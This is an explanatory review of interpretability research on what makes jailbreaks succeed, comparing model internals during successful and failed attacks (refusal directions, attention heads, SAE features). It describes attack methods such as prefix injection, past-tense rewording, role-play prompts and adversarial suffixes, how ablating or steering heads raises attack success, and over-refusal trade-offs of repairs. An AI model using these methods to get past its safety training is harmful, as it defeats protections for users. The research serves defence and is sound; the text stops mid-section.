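# Finding the model components behind successful attacks by comparing successes with failures

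## Attacks, model components and the success-versus-failure comparison

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway. Jailbreaks are one kind of attack, an input designed to make a model do something that it was trained to avoid or that its operator forbids. Many attacks fail, and a model may refuse a request under one attack but fully answer the same request under another. Researchers compare a model's internal activity during successful and failed attacks to find the parts whose activity differs.

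*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports tests of GPT-4 on 32 requests it should refuse, including a mild one about which tools would cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused that question when asked directly, but answered when the prompt also told it to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase, an attack called prefix injection. It refused all 32 requests under "evil confidant", a popular role-play attack. Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under prefix injection, but 6% under a near-copy that asked for the opening word "Hello!"

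Nobody outside OpenAI could examine GPT-4's internals to see what differed between successful and failed attacks. Wei and colleagues instead offered two hypotheses about training. In one, an attack makes following instructions conflict with the model's safety training. In the other, it puts the request in a format that safety training never covered. Testing such hypotheses against a model's internals requires public weights, so the work on components uses models that have them.

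### The parts, and the judge

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, write the update, leaving out normalization, as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the layer's two halves, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). Because the contributions add up, one can ask how much each part put in.

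Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens it reads, and another determines what it copies from them into the residual stream. A neuron is a single unit inside the MLP. Neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a dictionary of thousands:

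$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one SAE feature, $\phi$ is a non-linear function, and training keeps most entries at zero and $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Some models replace the single MLP with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A "component" can be a head, neuron, feature or expert.

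The comparison also needs a judge to label which attacks succeeded. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts it counts as successes. The result can depend on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong. The ASR was 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. In 31 of 50 final responses, one model had simply translated the request back into English. A comparison based on the keyword labels might therefore identify the components behind translation instead of those behind jailbreaks.

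Failed attacks are also mixed, because an attack can fail without the model refusing. When Wei and colleagues encoded requests in the ROT13 cipher, GPT-4 refused 22% of them and gave an unclear or off-topic reply to 62%.

### Refusal as a direction

Much of the later work measures components against a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position they subtracted one mean vector from the other:

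$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this for every layer and for each of the fixed template tokens between the user's words and the model's reply. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Two interventions supported the name. The first was ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. When Arditi and colleagues removed the part of every activation that lay along $r$, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell sharply. When they added $r$, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the physical benefits of yoga, which the model described as potentially dangerous. They concluded that the direction is necessary for refusal (without it the behaviour does not occur) and sufficient (changing it alone produces the behaviour). However, the effect of removing the direction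 could depend on the system prompt. On the HarmBench test set, Llama 2 7B without the direction reached an ASR of 79.9% with no system prompt but 22.6% with its default one.

The same study contains a small version of the stop-sign comparison, this time including the model's internal activations. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat refuses and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix (a carefully constructed string, usually meaningless to a human reader) that gets past refusal, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request was alone or had the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally write most to the refusal direction wrote far less to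 it, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues point out that this is one suffix on one small model. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that follows the instruction. At the earlier token, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the later token, instructions clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so the harmful instructions it accepted were grouped with the harmless ones.

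Clusters show only correlation, so the researchers added a causal test. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, worded so that a model would answer "Certainly" if it judged the prompt harmful and "No" otherwise. Pushing the model's representation of a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes models refuse harmless instructions when the question isn't appended.

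An attack could therefore work by keeping the model from recognizing harm or by keeping that recognition from leading to refusal, and the evidence on which of these happens is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed large. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) had found that effective attacks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the four models tested, but the size of the drop had no clear relation to how well the attack worked. The disagreement may come partly from where in the prompt harmfulness was measured. Ball and colleagues first measured it at a tag that closes the instruction, but that position also carries information about refusal, so they repeated the analysis over all tokens.

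Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from safety policy to inability, and finds that they are geometrically distinct, but that steering a model along any of them has much the same effect.

### Three ways to score a component

Write $a_c(x)$ for the activation of component $c$ on prompt $x$, $S$ for the set of successful attacks and $F$ for the failures. The basic score, the success-failure contrast, is a difference of means:

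$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a_c(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} a_c(x)$$

Researchers often read the activation at the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't written anything by then, so a difference in activation between successful and failed attacks can't simply reflect the text of a compliant or refusing reply.

Raw differences don't rank components fairly, because some components run on a larger scale than others. Suppose one head moves by 3 units but normally varies by 6, while another moves by 0.2 and normally varies by 0.05. The second has shifted by four standard deviations and the first by half of one. The standardized score is therefore $\Delta_c/\sigma_c$, with $\sigma_c$ some measure of ordinary spread. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, take the mean and spread on harmless prompts as the baseline. For a set of prompts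 $D$ they compute

$$z_D = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)] - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

where $s(x)$ is a head's output projected onto the refusal direction, traced back to that head, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ come from the harmless prompts. Subtract the $z$ of one set from that of another and $\mu_B$ cancels, which leaves a difference of means divided by $\sigma_B$. One side effect deserves some care: a component that is nearly silent on harmless text has a tiny $\sigma_B$, and so even a modest shift earns it a very high score.

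Neither score contains any information about the model's output. The gradient-weighted score does:

$$G_c = \Delta_c \cdot \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $R$ is a measure of refusal, such as the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, and the gradient is how fast $R$ changes when $a_c$ changes slightly. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the shift in this component changed $R$. If $G_c$ is strongly negative, the shift seen in successful attacks made the model less likely to refuse.

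Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to one pair of prompts at a time, a refused plain request and a successful attack version of it. Their $R$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of the first reply token in the two runs. For each token and each SAE direction, they multiply the gradient of $R$ by the difference between the two runs' activations. This estimates the effect of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Testing every patch directly would take a forward pass for each, whereas the gradient gives estimates for all of them at once. Kumar and Ahuja then apply the most promising patch and recompute.

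### Why a large difference may do little

A component can differ greatly between successes and failures while the gradient is close to zero, because later layers make little use of it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that this is common among SAE features. Some features track the input, others drive the output, and few do both. One of their examples, from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, responds to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the generated text, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school". Input-tracking features dominate the early layers, and an attack template full of odd role-play language will presumably activate many of them whether or not it works.

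Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs, including a difference of means, can determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect without strong assumptions about the model's shape. Observed prompts show how the output varies only over the activations those prompts produce. Zeroing a feature, or adding to it, usually moves the activation vector somewhere none of the prompts reached. Two models could therefore agree on every observed prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the intervention.

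Guo and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, which Gemma 2 9B completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed that probability. Zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit to the activations was only a quarter of the size. They chose this example after the fact, but the aggregate results agree with it. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, gradients correctly predicted the direction of a single feature's ablation effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression on observed activations. One reason for the gap is that a regression that uses only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

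The example doesn't involve refusal, but the argument applies to any output we measure. It is a reason to prefer $G_c$ to the other two scores, though a gradient describes the effect of small changes and an ablation may be a large one.

### Four comparisons under one name

The formula for $\Delta_c$ works for any two groups of prompts, and papers on why jailbreaks succeed have used quite different groups.

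| Comparison | Held fixed | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request against harmful request | No attack in either group | Harmfulness and refusal, often subject and wording too |
| Refused plain request against successful attack | The request | Presence of an attack and the outcome, together |
| Same request with and without an attack wrapper | The request | Presence of an attack; the outcome varies from pair to pair |
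| Successful attack against failed attack | An attack is present in both groups | The outcome, and any requests or attack styles that go with it |

Comparing harmless with harmful requests yields the refusal direction. Careful versions of this comparison make the two groups more similar. For example, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one while keeping most of its words. The comparison can show where a model detects harm or prepares a refusal, but it includes no attacks, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation.

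Yin and colleagues, like Kumar and Ahuja, compare refused plain requests with successful attacks on the same requests. From about 10,000 attack samples, Yin and colleagues kept only 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. Holding the request fixed removes differences of subject, but the prompt's style and the model's response still change together. If an attention head is less active in the successful attacks, the reason may be that the model is about to comply or that the prompt now contains three hundred words of role-play. These pairs alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but a comparison with failed attacks in the same style could. If the head is also less active in the failed attacks, its reduced activity isn't enough to explain the success.

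Ball and colleagues studied 25 types of attack that wrap a request in added text. For each type, they subtracted the model's activation on the plain request from its activation on the wrapped one, then averaged the differences over 352 requests to get one vector. Their main analysis kept only the more effective types, but each average still combined successful and failed attempts. One type they kept, which asks for the answer as a poem, succeeded on about 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. The vectors therefore describe how the added text changes the model's activations, and some of that change may be unrelated to whether the attack works.

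Wrappers can even make refusal more likely. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on the same prompts, plain and under attack. The overall rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses. One of the possible explanations they list is that those systems recognize the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse it for that reason.

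Only the last comparison in the table compares successful attacks with failed ones. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) is the clearest example, and it explicitly contrasts this comparison with earlier studies of refusal, of attack types and of harmful versus benign prompts. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, recorded 10,800 attempts, and used an automated judge to label the responses of five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the activation at the last prompt token, to predict which attempts would succeed. On balanced sets of successes and failures, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

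Successful and failed attacks can differ in more than their outcome. On the Mistral model in the study, the median attack method succeeded 26% of the time, while a role-play prompt called AIM succeeded more than 90% of the time. If all the attempts are pooled, AIM prompts will be overrepresented in the success group, and a feature that only detects AIM's wording will show a large $\Delta_c$. The usual remedy is to compare matched pairs of one success and one failure that share the request or the attack family.

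Some designs fit more than one row of the table. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) pair each attack with a harmless prompt on another subject, for instance an order to ignore all training with a question about photosynthesis. Subject, harmfulness and the presence of an attack therefore all change together. They then examine which of the resulting differences correlate with success, which does compare successful with failed attacks, but only 4 of their 30 attacks succeeded.

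Researchers have drawn three competing conclusions from these comparisons. Yin and colleagues trace success to a small set of attention heads that many kinds of attack suppress, and others have made similar claims for neurons and experts. Kumar and Ahuja hold that each successful attack needs its own explanation, usually a short one. In a Llama model, about six changes to the internal activations were enough on average to restore refusal. Wagle and colleagues think attacks succeed through many redundant routes, since removing the three top-ranked features did not restore refusal in any of their four successful attacks. These views differ on four questions. Does a comparison find what made an attack succeed, or only its writing style? How much does the result depend on which examples the researchers kept and how a judge labelled them? Do the same components appear with other attacks, in other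 models and on repeated runs? Does changing those components directly change the model's answer?

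## The case that a few attention heads let attacks through

A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 1,024 attention heads, and researchers who hold this view trace much of an attack's effect to about ten of them. It makes sense to look at heads first because attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, while an MLP works on each token's vector separately. An attack's wording can therefore change the vector at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply, only through attention heads.

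A head could let an attack through in two ways. It might carry something from the attack that makes an answer more likely, in which case switching the head off should bring refusals back. Or it might normally carry the signal to refuse, which the attack suppresses. Switching off such a head should make the model answer harmful requests even without an attack. Across seven attacks on five models, He and colleagues saw components that favour agreement become more active and components that favour refusal become less active. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, looked for heads that help an attack, while Yin and colleagues looked for heads that an attack suppresses.

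### An attack that changes little but the tense

Park and colleagues studied an attack from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). The attack turns a request into a question about the past, so that "How do I cut down a stop sign?" becomes "How did people cut down stop signs?" Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests 20 times. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of the 20 rewordings drew an unsafe answer. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 1% for the plain requests, 57% with one rewording per request, and 88% with all 20.

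Rewording the requests in the future tense also worked on GPT-4o, with a 61% success rate, so the past tense isn't the whole explanation. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the past tense reached 53% and the future tense only 5%.

This attack is well suited to comparing successes with failures because it changes a few words of a request, and its successful versions look much like its failed ones. A role-play attack, by contrast, can add hundreds of words.

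Park and colleagues followed the same setup on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a full and harmful answer. The researchers selected two groups of cases from the results. In the "False-to-True" cases, the model refused the present-tense request but answered the past-tense one. In the "Always-False" cases, it refused both. Both groups contain the change of tense, but it alters the outcome only in the False-to-True group.

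### Scoring the connections

The next step is to treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later one through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. Testing edges one at a time with activation patching is slow, because even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 edges.

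Park and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It estimates the importance of every edge from two runs of the model, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. Here the clean run uses the past-tense request and the corrupted run uses the present-tense one. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is

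$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

The term $z_u - z'_u$ is the difference between what $u$ writes in the clean run and what it writes in the corrupted run. $L$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved, in this case by KL divergence, and the derivative is its gradient with respect to the input to $v$. An edge therefore scores high if the tense changes what $u$ writes and if the change matters to the output by way of $v$. This is the gradient-weighted score $G_c$ again, applied to a connection instead of a component. (Hanna and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign of every score but not its size.)

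The sum is the integrated-gradients part, where $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of these embeddings, moving in equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and averages the gradients.

Averaging helps because a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose an activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. As the activation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, $L$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and $L$ is flat everywhere else. The slope at 1 is zero, so the effect estimated from that gradient alone would be zero. The average slope over the whole path is −0.8, which is the true effect. KL divergence always has this problem at the clean input, because the divergence of the clean predictions from themselves is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero too. Hanna and colleagues found that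 five blends were enough for their tasks, while Park and colleagues used 100.

A circuit should also pass a faithfulness test. The researcher replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted run, then checks whether the behaviour remains. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from the single-gradient version, and often more so. Refusing a request is a much less precisely defined behaviour than choosing a verb, so these results only modestly support using the method here.

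### Subtracting the failures

Park and colleagues built circuits for successful and failed attacks. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, repeated the process with five wordings of a refusal, and thinned the results with a threshold. Then they looked for components that appeared only in the success circuits. Every MLP appeared in both sets of circuits, so only attention heads remained: 11 in Llama, 10 in OLMo, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Qwen.

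A comparison with Sahara, an older algorithm that finds heads important to safety in general, gives some support to subtracting the failure circuits. When Park and colleagues ran Sahara on Llama, it often selected heads common to the success and failure circuits, and less often heads found only in the success circuits. The subtraction had evidently removed many of the heads involved in refusal generally.

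The comparison may have left in an unwanted difference, though, because Park and colleagues ran each prompt with a reply after it. In the False-to-True cases, the model's harmful answer followed the past-tense prompt and a refusal followed the present-tense one. In the Always-False cases, a safe reply followed both prompts. A head that merely responds to the difference between a compliant reply and a refusal could therefore appear only in the success circuits, whatever its role in the attack.

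The two groups also contain different requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the attack works less well on harassment and disinformation than on hacking and fraud, probably because harassment and disinformation requests contain more words that mark them as harmful. Some of the heads may reflect these differences in subject. Circuits found with this family of methods can also change when researchers resample the prompts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) both report.

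### Switching the heads off

The direct test was to set the output of these heads to zero and repeat the attack. The table shows the results of this test and of a later repair. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark that the model refuses.

| Model | Heads found | ASR, original | ASR, heads zeroed | ASR, repaired | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, repaired |
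|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 42% | 29% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 38% | 34% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 28% | 22% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random heads lowered the ASR by only 1 or 2 points. The ASR also hardly changed in a more demanding control, for which Park and colleagues chose heads they had earlier linked to time-specific facts. One might expect those heads to matter for an attack based on tense.

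In Llama, removing about 1% of the heads stopped nearly a third of the successful attacks. That is a large effect for so few heads, but more than two thirds of those attacks still succeeded without them. In Gemma, the number of successful attacks fell by four per hundred requests, only two or three more than when random heads were removed.

The true effect could be larger than these figures suggest because of how the attack is scored. If one success in 20 rewordings is enough, the attack fails on a request only when all 20 rewordings fail. When each rewording has a 10% chance of working, the attack succeeds on about 88% of requests. Halving that chance to 5% still leaves a success rate of about 64%, which removes only about a quarter of the recorded successes.

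Zeroing is also a crude intervention. Hanna and colleagues note that zero can lie outside the range of values that later layers normally receive, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Zeroing the 11 heads in Llama lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3 points. Park and colleagues similarly object that zeroing disturbs the refusal mechanism downstream but does not change the assessment that triggers the harmful answer.

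Two other studies found heads whose removal reduces attack success. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) separates "continuation heads", which help a jailbreak succeed by favouring the continuation of text, from "safety heads", which support refusal. On one of three request sets, Llama 2 7B had a baseline ASR of 58%. Zeroing three continuation heads lowered it to 44%, zeroing three safety heads raised it to 75%, and zeroing three random heads left it at 58%. On the other two sets, zeroing three continuation heads lowered the ASR by 5 or 6 points.

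The second study concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025, a different team from the other Yin and colleagues) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at each token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and ablating 3% of heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. But they chose these heads by their contribution to the probe's score, so the result doesn't show that the heads differ between successful and failed attacks.

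### The repair and its price

Because zeroing left most of the attacks working, Park and colleagues tried something finer. A head's output is a vector with many channels, and they trained one multiplier for each channel of each selected head:

$$H'_j = H_j \odot s_j$$

Here $H_j$ is the output of head $j$, $s_j$ is its vector of multipliers, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Training adjusted only the multipliers, to make a standard refusal more likely in reply to the attack prompts. In Llama this lowered the ASR from 42% to 13%, but MMLU also fell from 68.2 to 64.3. In Gemma, MMLU fell much further, from 72.2 to 50.3.

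A second stage, which they call preventative fine-tuning, repaired most of that damage. They kept the multipliers in place, fine-tuned the model's own weights on refusals, and then removed the multipliers. They reasoned that while the vulnerable heads are altered, the model has to learn to refuse without depending on them. The ASR fell to 8% in Llama and MMLU returned to 68.2.

The method also raised over-refusal, from 28.9% to 66.8% in Llama and more than fivefold in Qwen. Park and colleagues describe it as minimizing over-refusal, which is fair only in comparison with other ways of getting the ASR so low. They also fine-tuned Llama without targeting any heads. With 5% refusals in the training data, the ASR was 21% and over-refusal was 50.8%; with 30% refusals, the figures were 3% and 80.3%. A straight line between those two results gives an over-refusal rate of about 72% at an ASR of 8%.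 By that rough measure, targeting the heads led to about 5 points less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning in Llama, and about 18 points less in Qwen.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that ordinary training can stop the attack. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture with 5% refusals of past-tense requests, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Those harmless requests come from a different test, so the side effects aren't directly comparable.

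The repair is weaker evidence about the heads themselves than the zeroing is. Fine-tuning can change weights anywhere in the model, and the same training applied to random heads also lowered the ASR.

### Do these heads detect tense?

Park and colleagues then asked what the heads do. For each of the 11 heads in Llama, they trained a linear probe to tell past-tense prompts from present-tense ones using that head's activations alone. The probe for the best head was 76.6% accurate, and those for two others were 73.4% and 71.9% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining probes did no better than guessing.

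In their account, the heads lie upstream of refusal, detect the past tense, and pass on a signal that marks the request as a historical question. Refusal then doesn't start, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The probe results support it only modestly. Tense is usually visible in the first few words of these questions, so 77% isn't impressive for a tense detector. Park and colleagues probed only the heads they had already selected, so there is no baseline for how well an arbitrary head would do. They also found that intervening on just the most tense-sensitive heads worked less well than intervening on the full set, so the set must contribute something besides tense detection.

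The failed attacks are also in the past tense, so a head that responded only to tense would behave the same way in both groups, and a plain difference of activations would cancel it out. Such a head can still show up in the comparison because EAP-IG also multiplies by a gradient. The tense signal may be equally strong in the failed attacks but have no effect on the output there. If so, the attack works through these heads, but the difference between successes and failures lies elsewhere, in whatever determines whether later layers respond to the signal.

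Results from the repaired model are consistent with that reading. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuits, ten of Llama's 11 heads had dropped out of the success-only list. Yet some of the heads that had been best at classifying tense became slightly better at it, one going from 71.9% to 73.4%. The repaired model apparently still detects the past tense but no longer answers because of it. It is unclear how far this account extends beyond tense, since the same method gave shorter and mostly different lists of heads for two other attacks.

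### Heads that attacks suppress

Yin and colleagues started from the refusal direction rather than a circuit. Their main experiments tested Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B against attacks including optimized suffixes, prompts rewritten by another language model, and many-shot prompts, which fill the context with examples of compliance.

They began by asking how much each head could contribute to refusal. If a linear layer turns an input $x$ into $y = Wx$, then

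$$\langle y, r\rangle = \langle x, W^\top r\rangle$$

so the part of the input that matters for direction $r$ in the output is the part along $W^\top r$. A head copies information through two linear maps, a value matrix $W_V$ that extracts it from a token and an output matrix $W_O$ that writes it to the residual stream. Starting from the refusal direction at a middle layer, Yin and colleagues worked backwards:

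$$r_v^{(l,h)} = \big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\!\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\!\top} r_v^{(l,h)}$$

The vector $r_v^{(l,h)}$ is the refusal direction mapped into the output space of head $h$ in layer $l$. The second equation maps the direction to the layer below, where the procedure repeats. A head's score on a prompt is its output at the end of the instruction, projected onto its $r_v$.

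This approximation leaves out the MLPs and normalization, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The recursion as written also omits the residual stream's direct path from one layer to the next, because $r^{(l-1)}$ contains only the sum over heads. An early head's score therefore reflects only the routes that pass through another head in every layer in between.

Next they compared the distributions of each head's scores on different kinds of prompt, using the overlap coefficient:

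$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap coefficient is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. Yin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by that much when their means are about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

Yin and colleagues first kept only the heads that separated refused harmful requests from harmless ones, with an overlap below 0.5. They then compared each remaining head's scores on the refused requests with its scores on successful attacks. If the overlap was above 0.5, they counted the head as unaffected by the attack. If it was below 0.5, they called the head "adversarially compromised" when its scores fell and "safety-aligned" when they rose; "suppressed" and "persistent" are plainer names.

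Of the 416 heads analysed in Llama 3 8B, 80 were unaffected, 21 were suppressed and 17 were persistent. Of the 480 in Llama 2 7B, 43 were unaffected, 20 were suppressed and 19 were persistent. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the persistent heads were mostly in the middle layers. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. Llama 3 8B has 7 suppressed heads at 0.4 and 45 at 0.6.

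To test causation, Yin and colleagues took harmful requests that the models refuse, with no attack attached, and pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal. Changing 8 heads in each model raised the ASR to 95% in Llama 3 8B, from about 0%, and to 81.6% in Llama 2 7B. Changing random heads in the same way gave an ASR of only 4% in Llama 3 8B (21 heads) and 10.2% in Llama 2 7B (20 heads). The sample replies they print remain coherent, but they ran no general capability tests on the altered models.

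They also examined which part of the prompt suppresses the heads. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its score divides exactly into one contribution per token. Tokens in the harmful request contributed about the same to both kinds of head, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. Tokens in the attack template lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the persistent heads' scores by about as much.

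The persistent heads help explain why a successful attack doesn't completely hide harmfulness. When Yin and colleagues ablated these heads under attack, activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama 2 7B and 14% in Llama 3 8B. But the attacks had already cut this activity by 44% and 28%, respectively, so the signal that persists is weaker.

A detector that reads only these activations, with no training of its own, still identified harmful prompts across ten datasets about as well as WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. Its average F1 score was 0.888 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, where 1 is perfect.

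### How far the suppression result goes

Yin and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded, so they can't tell whether failed attacks suppress the same heads just as strongly. *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* also compares a refused prompt with a successful variant of it. The token analysis doesn't answer this question either, because failed attacks contain template tokens too.

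The closest thing to the missing control is the random-suffix comparison by Arditi and colleagues, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't account for the suppression. A fluent attack that fails would be a stricter comparison than a random string.

The causal test is open to a different objection. Yin and colleagues built their intervention from the refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing this direction throughout a model stops it from refusing. Pushing heads against the same direction was therefore likely to reduce refusals, whether or not real attacks work that way.

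The test on random heads partly addresses this objection, since the same procedure had little effect on them. But the size of the push depends on how strongly a head's weights connect to the refusal direction, so a random head with a weak connection gets a weak push. A stricter control would use heads that connect just as strongly but that attacks don't affect, perhaps some of the 80 unaffected heads in Llama 3 8B. Yin and colleagues did suppress the persistent heads, but they used attack prompts and measured middle-layer activity, not refusals. They also chose the strength of the push for its effect on the model's output instead of matching it to the suppression that attacks cause.

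They claim less than the headline numbers might suggest. They say that suppressing these heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, and they explicitly don't claim that real attacks work only this way. The experiment supports this claim, but it doesn't show that an attack would fail if the heads were protected from it. Testing that would require restoring the heads' normal activity during a successful attack and seeing whether the model refuses again.

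The number of heads that must be changed also grows with model size. In Llama 3 70B, changing 8 suppressed heads left the ASR at about 7%, close to its baseline of 6%, and changing about 40 heads raised it above 95%. Yin and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it rests on 50 requests.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports finding no compact refusal circuit in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ablating any one of its 336 heads left the refusal rate unchanged. Broader ablation could end the refusals, but it also reduced the replies to garbage, for harmless prompts as much as for harmful ones. This doesn't directly contradict Yin and colleagues, who altered several heads at once and actively pushed them against refusal. When only one head is missing, the others can still carry the signal. The curves from Yin and colleagues are S-shaped, with little change for the first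 few heads and then a steep rise, as one would expect if several heads contribute to refusal and it fails only when enough of them are suppressed together.

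## The same case for neurons and for experts

Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, nearly 450 for every attention head. A search among neurons can be more precise than one among heads, but it is harder because a single neuron usually has little effect on the answer, other neurons may compensate for its absence, and some of the many candidates will differ between two groups of prompts by chance. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, so even correctly identifying one leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. The router can also leave an expert out altogether.

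### Neurons that safety training changes

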